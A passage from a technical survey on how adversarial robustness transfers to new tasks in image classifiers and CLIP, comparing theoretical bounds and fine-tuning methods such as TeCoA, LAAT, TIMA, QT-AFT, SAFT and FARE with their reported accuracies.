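| ImageNet to Intel Image | 1/255 | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% |

With the CIFAR-100 network, retraining only the linear layer preserved far more robustness on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image than fine-tuning did. With the ImageNet network, it failed on the two datasets of small images, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255, and fine-tuning did better. Nern and colleagues attribute this to enlarging the 28- and 32-pixel images to 256 pixels, which makes them unlike anything in ImageNet. Fine-tuning lets the features adjust to them. Enlargement cannot be the whole explanation, because Shafahi and colleagues also moved from ImageNet to enlarged CIFAR-10 images with a new linear layer and kept 22.66% robust accuracy at 5/255. The networks and their training also differed, and features that are robust on ImageNet evidently need not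 be robust on every dataset.

### What the theorems of Nern and colleagues guarantee

Nern and colleagues also proved how the robustness of a linear classifier depends on its features. They write the network as *f*(*x*) = *W g*(*x*), where *g* produces the features and *W* is the last layer, with one row per class. They assume that the loss changes by at most *C*₁ times the change in the scores and always lies between 0 and *C*₂. They also assume *n* test images drawn independently from the new task, for a network fixed beforehand. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

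$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} - L \;\le\; \Lambda(W)\, C_1\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

*L* is the expected loss on clean images and *L*adv is the expected loss under the worst attack. For cross-entropy, *C*₁ is 2 and Λ(*W*) is the length of the longest row of *W*. The average in the middle is the adversarial sensitivity score, which measures how far an attacker can move the features of a typical image. The last term allows for sampling error and shrinks as *n* grows.

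A second theorem concerns a single image to which the classifier gives the answer *y*. No attack within the budget can change the answer if it moves the features by no more than

$$\min_{j\neq y}\;\frac{(w_y-w_j)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert}$$

Here *w*ⱼ is the row of *W* for class *j*. This is the margin condition when all the drift points in the worst direction. In the invented cat photograph, "cat" led "dog" by 0.024 and the two class vectors were 0.632 apart, so no drift shorter than 0.038 could have changed the answer. The attack moved the embedding by 0.055, which is more than this limit.

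If the rows of *W* are not too long, a small sensitivity score guarantees that an attack adds little to the loss of a linear classifier. The classifier may still be inaccurate, since features that were the same for every image would have a score of zero and be useless. A large score does not prove that a classifier is fragile, because the attack may move the features in harmless directions. After transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, only 13.4% of the test images met the condition of the second theorem, but 42.2% withstood the attack.

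The theorems do not show that features robust on the source data will be robust on new data. Checking this requires measuring the score on images from the new task, which need no labels. For the ImageNet network, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, consistent with the failures in the table. Even the measured score is not a strict guarantee, because PGD may miss the change that moves the features furthest.

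Nern and colleagues ran their image-classification experiments on convolutional networks without a text encoder, but their theorems also cover CLIP. The theorems do not require *W* to be learned from data, so its rows can be text embeddings multiplied by CLIP's scale. The bound on the loss is then very loose. With a scale of 100, the drift of 0.055 in the cat example allows the loss to rise by 11, but it rose by about 1.3.

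*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) bases a training method on a similar bound. The bound splits the adversarial loss on a new task into the new classifier's ordinary loss on clean images and a term that needs no labels. Pretraining reduces the label-free term, so the user only has to train a classifier in the ordinary way. The scores of Nern and colleagues suggest a weakness in this method, because the label-free term still depends on the images and may be much larger on unfamiliar ones.

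### Learning robust features from many tasks

Other theorists have asked when training on several tasks yields features that make a new task easier to learn robustly. *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations* (2021) analyses a simple model in which all tasks share one linear projection of the input. In that model, adversarial training can help only when the data have additional structure, such as tasks with different signal-to-noise ratios or a sparse useful signal.

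Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, allow complex features such as those of a deep network. The learner first runs adversarial training on *t* source tasks with *n* examples each, using shared features and a separate predictor for each task. It then freezes the features and adversarially trains a new predictor on *m* labelled examples of the target task. For losses that satisfy conditions like those of Nern and colleagues, the adversarial loss on the target exceeds the best achievable by an amount of order

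$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,C(F)}{n}+\frac{d\,C(H)}{nt}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(F)}{m}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. *C*(*H*) measures the complexity of the possible feature networks and *C*(*F*) that of the predictors, *d* is the number of input dimensions and *k* the number of features. The large quantity is normally *C*(*H*), and the formula divides it by *nt*, the total number of source examples. The *m* target examples only have to pay for the simple predictor, so a small labelled dataset may be enough.

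The result assumes robust task diversity, which means that, for any choice of features, the avoidable adversarial loss on the target is at most a constant times the avoidable adversarial loss on the source tasks, plus a small error. This assumes much of what is in dispute about CLIP, that features robust on the source tasks will also work for the target. Watkins and colleagues show how much data the learner needs under this assumption. They also assume that inputs in all tasks come from the same distribution, which would be true of two sets of questions about the same photographs but is not true of ImageNet and satellite images.

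### Robust in-context learning

In-context learning requires no retraining, because a transformer classifies a new example using a few labelled examples of the task, called demonstrations, included in its input. In *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) analysed single-layer transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. After adversarial pretraining on many tasks, these models could classify robustly in unseen tasks from clean demonstrations. Kumano et al. attribute this to the models' ability to focus on the new task's robust features.

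That analysis limited the expected margin under attack, which does not determine robust accuracy. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a result about the error itself, for transformers with several layers. Every task in this theory has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and an input is *x* = *yUa*. Here *y* is the label, *a* is a random vector from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and *U* is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the vector. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each has its own *U*, so they contain the same mixture of strong and weak features in different directions. The attacker may move the input by a limited distance, smaller than the length of μ. The most robust classifier possible for a task scores inputs with the weights

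$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero if there is no attack and grows with the attacker's budget.

An invented task with two features shows what τ does. The first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 20, because the second feature is weak but reliable, and accuracy on clean inputs is 98.7%. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.54 can push the second feature far past zero, which cuts accuracy with these weights to 0.5%. For an attack of this size, τ is 1 and the best weights are about 0.5 and 0.2, which give 86% accuracy on clean inputs and 69% under attack.

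Because the tasks share μ and Σ, the right balance between strong and reliable features is the same in all of them. The transformer can learn it in pretraining and work out the directions of a new task from the demonstrations. Kumano proved that an adversarially pretrained transformer with enough layers comes within a margin of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}$$

of the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, where *T* is the number of pretraining tasks and *N* the number of demonstrations. Standard pretraining leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations, except in the special case where the best weights are proportional to μ with or without an attacker. Robustness also takes more labels. For inputs with *d* dimensions, robust prediction needs on the order of √*d* demonstrations to come as close to its best possible error as ordinary prediction comes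 with one.

Kumano tested ordinary six-layer transformers on two-class tasks made from real images, with classes that did not occur in pretraining. Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 23.8% to 62.4% on Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects. Clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 78.0% to 74.6% on Caltech-256. Always giving the same answer would score 50% if both classes are equally common, so the Tiny-ImageNet result is barely above that baseline and the Caltech-256 result supports the view more clearly.

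Like CLIP, Kumano's transformers take on new tasks with fixed weights, which makes this the closest of the theoretical settings to zero-shot classification. But the transformers are given labelled inputs that show which directions separate the classes, while CLIP is given class names, and nothing in the proof suggests that names could replace labelled inputs. The unseen tasks in the theory are also much more alike than those CLIP has to handle, and Kumano leaves tasks with different means or covariances to future work.

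### Labels from the new task

Mao and Yang's claim that one-hot adversarial training can secure only its own task is too strong for features, as these results show. In several experiments, a linear layer trained on the features with only clean images of a new task kept a substantial part of their robustness. The claim still holds for the finished classifier, which has no outputs for the new classes until someone supplies labelled examples of them.

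Adapting a model with even a few labels from the new task is a different problem from zero-shot transfer. *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests the two separately on CLIP. In the few-shot tests, CLIP adapts to a dataset using a few labelled images per class. In the zero-shot tests, it adapts on 16 images per class from ImageNet and then classifies images from other datasets.

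The labels also let a new linear layer correct for damage that zero-shot CLIP cannot. If adversarial training has rotated the image embeddings away from the text embeddings, the new layer can learn class vectors that fit the rotated embeddings. The experiments with frozen features therefore show that an encoder can remain robust, but zero-shot CLIP can use that robustness on a new task only if the text embeddings still align with the image embeddings of their classes.

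## The view that the structure of language carries robustness to new tasks

Zero-shot CLIP classifies with text embeddings, so its image encoder's robustness can transfer to a new task only through them. According to the language view, these embeddings are also why robustness transfers. CLIP's text encoder places related classes close together, so an image encoder that learns to resist attacks on images of lions should also resist many attacks on images of tigers. TeCoA was the first fine-tuning method for CLIP to use text in this way. Later methods try to improve the text, either by moving the class vectors further apart or by replacing class names with fuller descriptions.

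### The TeCoA loss and one training step

TeCoA puts cross-entropy with fixed text embeddings into the min-max problem of adversarial training. With *f* for the image encoder, θ for its weights, *w*ₖ for the text embedding of class *k* and 𝒟 for the source dataset, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{s\,w_y\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s\,w_k\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta)}}\right]$$

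Xu and Sun describe TeCoA as changing the goal from classifying attacked images correctly to keeping them aligned with their texts. The two goals are the same on the source dataset, because CLIP classifies an image correctly exactly when the image's embedding is closest to the embedding of the right text.

The text encoder never changes, so it needs to encode the class names only once. As in standard adversarial training, each step uses PGD to find a pixel change that lowers the image's similarity to the correct text relative to the wrong texts, then updates the image encoder to lower the loss on the altered image.

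In the invented cat example, the attack raised the loss from 0.09 to 1.38 by turning the embedding about three degrees towards "dog". The gradient pushes the embedding back along the difference between the two class vectors, (0.52, −0.36). If the new weights move the embedding of the same attacked photograph about halfway back, to (0.58, 0.815), the probability of "cat" rises from 25% to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37. The vectors for "cat" and "dog" stay fixed, so the encoder can lower the loss only by placing image embeddings better relative to them.

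### Why related class names could help

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, illustrate the argument with four classes. A model trains on attacked images of tables and lions, then has to tell chairs from tigers. The text encoder embeds "chair" near "table" and "tiger" near "lion", a property Li and colleagues call semantic consistency.

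The margin condition shows what the property can contribute. Write *e*₁ for the step from "table" to "chair" and *e*₂ for the step from "lion" to "tiger". The effect of a drift *d* on the lead of "chair" over "tiger" is then

$$(w_{\text{chair}}-w_{\text{tiger}})\cdot d \;=\; (w_{\text{table}}-w_{\text{lion}})\cdot d \;+\; (e_1-e_2)\cdot d$$

Training has already limited the harm an attacker can do through the first term on the right. The last term is at most the length of *e*₁ − *e*₂ times the length of the drift, so it stays small if both new classes lie close to their relatives.

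In the earlier two-dimensional example, the new task with the difference (0.96, 0.28) withstood the attack because its difference is 16 degrees from the source task's (1, 0). The task that failed, with the difference (0.6, 0.8), is 53 degrees away. With the same clean margin and the same limits on drift, any new task is safe if its difference is within about 20 degrees of the source difference. A source dataset with many classes protects many differences, so a new task's difference is more likely to be close enough to one of them.

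The same algebra shows where the argument fails. Chairs and stools are both close to tables, so the difference between them consists entirely of small steps away from "table", and learning to separate tables from lions does not help separate chairs from stools. If the language view is right, transfer should therefore be good when the new classes resemble different source classes and poor when they are all varieties of one thing.

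Results for TeCoA fit this expectation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at 1/255. TeCoA's robust accuracy was 77% of its clean accuracy on STL-10 and 75% on Caltech-101, both sets of everyday objects, but 39% on car models and 29% on aircraft models. However, FARE, which trains without text, shows the same pattern, with 63% on STL-10 and 6% on aircraft. Fine distinctions have small clean margins, which are easy to overturn however the model was trained.

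### Class texts that lie too close together

Li and colleagues share the language view but object to TeCoA because CLIP's text embeddings of the classes, though they may be related in the right way, are too close together. In the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the embeddings of the CIFAR-100 classes have an average cosine similarity of 0.76, an angle of about 40 degrees. Across the five versions they measured, the average ranged from 0.70 to 0.78. The sentence template does not explain this closeness, since random sentences from Wikipedia also had very similar embeddings.

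To see whether crowding matters, they adversarially trained a small network on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, pulling each image embedding towards a fixed vector for its class. With class vectors spread as far apart as possible, which have an average similarity of −0.01, training went normally. With CLIP's text embeddings accuracy rose slowly, and after 200 passes over the data it was still far lower. Li and colleagues explain that crowded class vectors lie close to the decision boundary and so leave more room for adversarial examples. If an image embedding sits exactly on its class vector, and the nearest other class has similarity *c* to it, the smallest drift that reaches the boundary is

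$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

This is 0.71 for vectors at right angles but only 0.35 at a similarity of 0.76.

The choice of loss probably explains part of the failure. If a loss only rewards closeness to the correct class vector, a useless network can score nearly as well as a good one. A network that gave every image the same embedding, at the center of the class vectors, would have an average similarity to them of about 0.87, so learning to tell the classes apart could improve the loss only slightly. TeCoA uses cross-entropy, which avoids this problem because it depends only on the differences between class vectors. The objection is therefore weaker against TeCoA than the experiment suggests.

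### LAAT's expansion of the class vectors

Li and colleagues' answer is LAAT, short for language-driven, anchor-based adversarial training, where "anchor" is their word for a fixed class vector. It spreads the text embeddings out before training begins:

1. Average the class vectors and scale the result to length one, which gives the centre of the crowd.
2. Measure the angle φᵢ between each class vector and the centre, and call the largest of these angles φ₀.
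3. Move each vector directly away from the centre until its angle is

$$\bar\varphi_i = 90^\circ\times\frac{\varphi_i}{\varphi_0}$$

If the outermost class is 40 degrees from the centre, it moves to 90 degrees, and a class at 20 degrees moves to 45. Each vector keeps its direction from the centre, so neighbouring classes should remain neighbours. For ViT-B/16, the average similarity falls from 0.76 to 0.20. A new class goes through the same expansion at test time, using φ₀ from the training classes.

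LAAT then trains with cross-entropy on these vectors and adds a smoothness term that rewards similar embeddings for the clean and attacked versions of an image. TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's own image encoder, whereas LAAT takes only the text embeddings from CLIP and trains a separate image model that has never learned from image captions. The text embeddings are therefore the model's only source of information about classes outside its training data, which makes LAAT an unusually direct test of whether the structure of language can carry robustness.

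Li and colleagues ran that test on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 with 64 classes for training and 20 others for testing. The model had to choose among five unseen classes, so random guessing would score 20%. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 as they added each part of the method.

| Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's class vectors, rewarding closeness only | 41.91% | 27.91% |
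| With expanded class vectors | 46.98% | 32.71% |
| With cross-entropy as well | 54.02% | 37.69% |
| With the smoothness term as well | 55.60% | 40.12% |

Under AutoAttack the complete method kept 36.45%. The best earlier method that Li and colleagues compared, which had one labelled image of each new class, scored 45.27% on clean images and 38.03% under the same PGD attack. They warn against reading much into the comparison, because a class name and an example image are different kinds of help. But the complete method's result is well above guessing, so text geometry can carry some robustness to unseen classes by itself. However, CIFAR-100 consists of 20 groups of five similar classes, so many of the unseen classes probably had close relatives in training. On MiniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the same test gave 25.24% under AutoAttack, not far above guessing.

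The table does not show how much of the gain comes from the expansion itself. Li and colleagues did not try cross-entropy on the original class vectors, so they may have credited the expansion with a gain that cross-entropy would have produced without it.

They also found that scaling up the similarities, as is usual, reduced robustness. Robust accuracy fell from 40.12% at LAAT's scale of 1 to 35.23% at about 14 and 32.51% at about 33. They don't explain why, but the gradient of cross-entropy suggests a reason. With a large scale, almost all the probability on wrong classes falls on the most confusable one, so training protects little besides the difference between that class and the correct one. With a scale of 1, the probabilities are nearly equal, so each step trains on the differences between the correct class and all the others. This gives some protection to more of the directions that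 a new task might need.

In a larger test, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet and attacked them on ten other datasets with 20-step PGD at 8/255. LAAT's ViT-B/32 averaged 19.9% accuracy under attack, while a TeCoA model of the same size, fine-tuned at the same budget with the original code, averaged 1.7%. LAAT did best on STL-10, at 41.12%, and worst on textures and scenes, at 4.59% and 4.30%. Li and colleagues suggest that texture and scene classes are too different from those in ImageNet. This is consistent with the language view, under which robustness should transfer poorly to classes unrelated to any in training.

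The gap to TeCoA is too wide to attribute to the class vectors. The two models also differ in starting point and training recipe, and Schlarmann and colleagues showed that a better recipe improves TeCoA considerably, at least at 1/255. A later comparison with matched training settings found a much smaller gap.

### TIMA's spacing and semantic margins

That comparison comes from *TIMA*, which agrees that the class texts are crowded but argues that LAAT's expansion disturbs the relations between classes that CLIP has learned, such as the closeness of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks, and so lowers clean accuracy on new tasks. Accuracy may also fall for a simpler reason, which is that moving the class vectors by a formula breaks their match with CLIP's image embeddings. This doesn't matter when the image model is trained from scratch, as in LAAT's own experiments, but a pretrained image encoder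 has to relearn how to match images to the class texts.

TIMA learns new positions for the text embeddings during training. For classes *j* and *k* and clean images *i*, it minimises

$$\sum_j\left[\sum_{k\neq j}\frac{1}{1+\|w_j-w_k\|^2}+\sum_i p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}\right]$$

The fraction is largest for close pairs. In the cat example, it is 0.71 for "cat" and "dog" but 0.33 for "cat" and "truck", so the loss pushes hardest on crowded classes. In the other term, *p* is the probability that the original CLIP gives to a class, and *q* is the probability with the adjusted text embeddings. This term grows when the adjusted embeddings change CLIP's answers on clean images, so it limits how far the embeddings can spread.

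TIMA also changes the loss for attacked images. It asks the correct class *i* to lead a rival *k* by a set margin, and the margin depends on how similar their texts are:

$$M_{ik}=\begin{cases} m\,(w_i\cdot w_k) & \text{if } \hat u\cdot w_k \ge \eta\,(\hat u\cdot w_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *û* is the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, and the default settings are *m* = 0.10 and η = 0.95. The condition selects incorrect classes that were nearly as close to the clean image as the correct class. For the cat photograph, "dog" meets the condition but "truck" does not. The texts for "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.8, so "cat" must lead "dog" by 0.08, more than three times its original lead of 0.024.

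*TIMA* gives two empirical reasons for these margins. First, raising the attack budget from 1/255 to a larger value changed a model's margins by about the same amount throughout training, so a bigger lead under small attacks should partly remain under large ones. Second, in a TeCoA model attacked at 8/255, the similarity of two class texts had a correlation of −0.685 with the lead of the wrong class over the right one. *TIMA* concludes that similar classes need more protection, but the correlation is poor support for this because geometry would produce it in any model. When two class vectors are close together, no embedding can be much nearer to one than to the other, so the wrong class can never lead by much. A better argument is that similar classes also have small clean margins, which a small drift can overturn.

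The table gives averages over 14 datasets for CLIP ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255. The averages include Tiny-ImageNet itself, and the attack is PGD.

| Method | Clean | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 53.81% | 28.00% | 8.35% |
| LAAT | 47.78% | 26.05% | 11.70% |
| TIMA | 59.31% | 32.69% | 21.65% |

LAAT has the lowest clean accuracy, as *TIMA* argues, and it beats TeCoA only at the larger budget, by about three points. Adding TIMA's parts to TeCoA one at a time suggests that the margins help more than the spacing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, TeCoA scored 7.06% alone, 23.62% with the new spacing and 31.56% with the margins. On ImageNet, TeCoA with only the margins scored 12.77%, higher than the complete method's 10.21%.

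The robust figures in this comparison are almost certainly too high. Under the same attack at 8/255, unmodified CLIP still classified 31.43% of STL-10 images correctly. When Li and colleagues used 20-step PGD at the same budget, even the original TeCoA model, which was adversarially trained at 1/255, scored only 0.98% on that dataset. The attack used in this comparison is therefore far from the worst case, and these figures can't establish how robust TIMA is at 8/255. When fine-tuned only on clean images, TIMA averaged 11.72% at 1/255, compared with 0.87% for the same training with TeCoA's loss. But unmodified CLIP averaged 8.37%, so most of TIMA's apparent robustness in this test was there before any fine-tuning.

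### Captions in place of class names

Spacing out the class vectors adds no information to them. A photograph of a man kneeling on grass with a large fish gets one ImageNet label, and the training loss does not refer to the man, his sunglasses or the grass. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* argues that this is why methods trained on class names overfit to the objects in the source dataset. It proposes quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning (QT-AFT), which builds attacks from full captions.

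A captioning model with about eight billion parameters, InternVL-2.5-8B, first describes every ImageNet image in about 50 words, which is roughly as much as CLIP's text encoder can take in. This took ten days on two graphics processors, while fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 afterwards took ten hours on one. With *v*ᵢ for the embedding of image *i*'s caption, *u*ᵢ for the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image and *u*′ᵢ for the new model's embedding of the attacked image, the loss for a batch is

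$$\sum_i\left[\|u_i'-u_i\|^2-\lambda\log\frac{e^{s\,v_i\cdot u_i'}}{\sum_j e^{s\,v_j\cdot u_i'}}\right]$$

The attacker runs ten steps of PGD to raise this loss, and training lowers it. The squared distance is a feature-matching term that keeps the new embeddings close to those of the original model and uses no text. FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses this term alone as its loss. The rest of the formula is TeCoA's cross-entropy with captions as class vectors, so each image is in effect its own class. In a batch of 128 images, each image has one correct caption and 127 wrong ones, which change from batch to batch. Over the whole of ImageNet, the model learns from differences between a great many descriptions, not only from those between a thousand class names.

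The main experiment used ImageNet as the source dataset and tested ViT-B/16 on 16 unseen datasets. The attacks were two PGD variants from AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 images per dataset.

| Method | Text in the loss | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Class names | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | None | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT with labels | Class names | 49.7% | 23.3% |
| QT-AFT | Captions | 51.6% | 25.8% |

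The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the text. Captions raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points and clean accuracy by 1.9 points on the unseen datasets, but lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet itself from 26.9% to 19.6%. One would expect this if class names tie robustness to the source classes and captions spread it more widely.

The advantage was much smaller in a larger model. With ViT-L/14, QT-AFT averaged 24.66% on 12 unseen datasets, slightly below FARE at 25.53% and TeCoA at 24.95%. These averages are distorted by PCAM, the tissue images with two possible answers. FARE scored 48.0% on PCAM with and without an attack, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same answer. QT-AFT scored 60.7% on clean PCAM images but only 28.4% under attack, which lowered its average. On the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT leads FARE by 0.8 points, compared with 3.7 points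 on the same datasets with ViT-B/16. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* used published weights for the larger TeCoA and FARE models, so differences in training may account for some of the change.

### An ensemble of descriptions for each class

In SAFT (semantic-aware adversarial fine-tuning), Zhang and colleagues keep one text target per class but improve the description. The method is motivated by attacks on six animal classes in ImageNet, in which adversarial images made against the template "A photo of a {label}" always became less similar to that template. Only 64.8% of them became less similar to longer descriptions written by a language model, and some became more similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such attacks exploit the wording of the template as much as the meaning of the class, and that the encoder learns less from training on them than it could.

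SAFT prompts a language model to describe what each class looks like. SAFT then keeps the five descriptions whose text embeddings are most similar to that of the class name, which is meant to remove hallucinated descriptions. The attack changes the image's pixels to lower its average similarity to the five descriptions, and training raises that similarity again.

Zhang and colleagues say that this forces the attack to succeed against several descriptions at once. The formula asks for less than that. With *t*ₖ for the embeddings of the *K* descriptions and *u*′ for that of the attacked image,

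$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k\cdot u' \;=\; \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} t_k\Big)\cdot u'$$

The average similarity to the descriptions equals the similarity to their average vector. An attack can lower this average without lowering the similarity to every description. SAFT changes the position of the class vector, which no longer depends on one phrase.

In the experiments, SAFT builds on the loss from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024). That method, TGA-ZSR, extends TeCoA with terms based on which parts of an image the text draws attention to. Comparing SAFT with TGA-ZSR therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the descriptions. With ViT-B/32, Tiny-ImageNet as the source dataset and 100-step PGD at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.35% on 15 unseen datasets and TGA-ZSR averaged 31.50%. Clean accuracy was about the same, at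 55.27% and 54.58%. Under AutoAttack at the same budget, SAFT's lead shrank from 3.85 points to 1.17 (30.06% against 28.89%). SAFT's PGD average had a standard deviation of 1.04 points over three runs, so a lead of 1.17 points could be due to chance.

If the descriptions made the encoder insensitive to wording, SAFT's lead should be larger with templates that neither model saw in training. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, the lead was 6.41 points with the training template and at most 6.96 points with twelve others, such as "a tattoo of the {label}". The gain carries over to new phrasings but hardly grows. This fits better with SAFT improving each class's position than with it making the encoder insensitive to wording.

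Zhang and colleagues also trained on ImageNet for a single pass. PMG-AFT, Wang and colleagues' method for keeping a TeCoA-style model close to the original CLIP, had the highest robust accuracy on unseen datasets. SAFT's robust accuracy was nearly as high and its clean accuracy was more than eight points higher, but richer text no longer gave it the lead in robustness it had with the smaller source dataset.

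### The prediction that better text gives better transfer

If the structure of language carries robustness to new tasks, then improving the text should improve transfer even when the images, the attack and the rest of the training stay the same. Researchers have tested this with text encoders that capture the relations between classes more accurately and with more detailed descriptions of each image.

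Li and colleagues trained LAAT with the text encoders of five versions of CLIP and measured how well each encoder grouped the classes of CIFAR-100. For every class, they counted how many of the five classes in its group, itself included, were among the five closest in text embedding. The ViT-B/16 encoder grouped best, with 61.4%, and also gave the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-FS, 40.12%. The encoder with the lowest grouping score, 54.4%, gave the lowest robust accuracy, 38.02%. However, ViT-B/32 grouped almost as well as ViT-B/16 but gave only 38.39%. With five encoders and a spread of two points in robust accuracy, this is only weak evidence that encoders that group classes better give higher robustness.

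*Quality Text, Robust Vision* compared captions from different models. Switching to a captioner a quarter of the size made the captions shorter, and robust accuracy on the unseen datasets fell from 25.8% to 24.7%. With a different small model that wrote about 50 words per image, accuracy was 25.5%. The amount of detail seems to matter more than the size of the captioner, which is consistent with the language view.

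The results of editing the captions are harder to interpret. Removing adjectives and adverbs lowered robust accuracy to 24.3%, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* infers that words for colour, shape and size help with unseen classes. But captions cut down to their nouns, which also lack adjectives and adverbs, scored 25.6%, almost the same as full captions, so adjectives can't be essential. Differences of a point or so between single training runs are more likely to be noise, and the drop to 24.7% with the smaller captioner may be too. Removing the nouns lowered robust accuracy more, to 23.2%, though on a dataset of textures, where the class names are adjectives such as "striped", it raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8%.

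SAFT's results also suggest that the relevance of the class descriptions matters more than their number. Without the step that discards poorly matching descriptions, robust accuracy fell from 35.35% to 33.64%, and using more than five descriptions per class did not help. Descriptions from a multimodal model that was given example images of each class led to a lower robust accuracy, 33.78%, and a slightly higher clean accuracy.

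If the structure of language carries robustness to new tasks, class vectors without that structure should transfer badly. Li and colleagues trained a model on evenly spread vectors unrelated to the meaning of the classes. Such vectors can't be derived from a new class's name, so they gave the model one labelled image of each new class. Its accuracy on CIFAR-FS under PGD was 32.79%, compared with 40.12% for LAAT, which was given only the names. This fits the prediction, but the models differed both in the vectors used for training and in how the new classes were specified. A single image may be a poorer guide to a class than its name.

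## The view that robustness transfers when the pretrained model is preserved

CLIP already classifies clean images well on tasks it wasn't trained for. On the preservation view, adversarial fine-tuning therefore only has to make the new model give each attacked image the output that the original model gives the clean version, without teaching it anything about classes. If the outputs always matched, then on any task the new model's robust accuracy would equal the original's clean accuracy, and the defender wouldn't have to know the task in advance.

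Training can match the model's outputs to those of the pretrained model only on images from the source dataset, so the view also depends on the match carrying over to other images. The methods differ mainly in whether they preserve the image embedding or something calculated from it, such as the class probabilities. An alternative is to keep the weights close to the original ones, for example by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights. Wang and colleagues object that such methods are not designed to improve robust accuracy. Their own method, which preserves predictions, did better than averaging on both clean and attacked images.

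### FARE's loss and its criticisms of TeCoA

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) preserves the image embedding itself. Schlarmann and colleagues designed it to avoid problems they saw in TeCoA. TeCoA trains only against the text embeddings of the ImageNet classes, so its loss doesn't measure how an image's similarity to other text changes. Schlarmann and colleagues blame this for TeCoA's large drops in clean accuracy on other datasets.

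TeCoA's loss also doesn't depend on the length of the image embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. If fine-tuning moved the cat photograph's embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4), the scores, the probabilities and the loss would stay the same. Zero-shot classification would not suffer, but a large vision-language model such as LLaVA uses CLIP's vectors at their full length and was trained on the original ones. Retraining the part of LLaVA that connects the image encoder to the language model could correct the mismatch. Schlarmann and colleagues see no such easy remedy for the fixed set of texts.

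With *f*₀ for the original image encoder, which stays frozen, and *f* for the one in training, FARE's loss for an image *x* is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the pixel change that moves the new embedding furthest from the original clean one, and the weight update then moves it back toward the original. The attack on the cat photograph moved its embedding by (−0.045, 0.032), which gives a loss of 0.003. Stretching the embedding to (3, 4) gives a loss of 16.

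The formula contains no labels and no text, so FARE could train on any collection of images. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair. They chose the squared distance because it preserves length and because, for vectors of length one, it equals two minus twice the cosine similarity. The choice matters little in practice, since replacing it with the sum of absolute differences only changed robust accuracy on unseen datasets at 2/255 from 33.7% to 33.9%.

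The unaltered image is within the attacker's budget, so a small loss guarantees that the new model's embedding of it is also close to the original model's. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore expected the new encoder to work in LLaVA without retraining. LLaVA's score for captioning clean photographs from the COCO dataset fell from 115.5 to 109.9 with their encoder and to 98.4 with a TeCoA encoder, both trained at a budget of 2/255.

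The result is surprising because FARE's loss covers only the single vector that summarises the image, while LLaVA instead uses the vectors for all the image patches from the second-to-last layer. Extending the loss to all the vectors took more memory and did not improve results in early experiments. FARE evidently preserves more of the encoder than its loss measures. But the captions are poor evidence for the criticism about length, because LLaVA does not use the vector whose length TeCoA leaves unconstrained.

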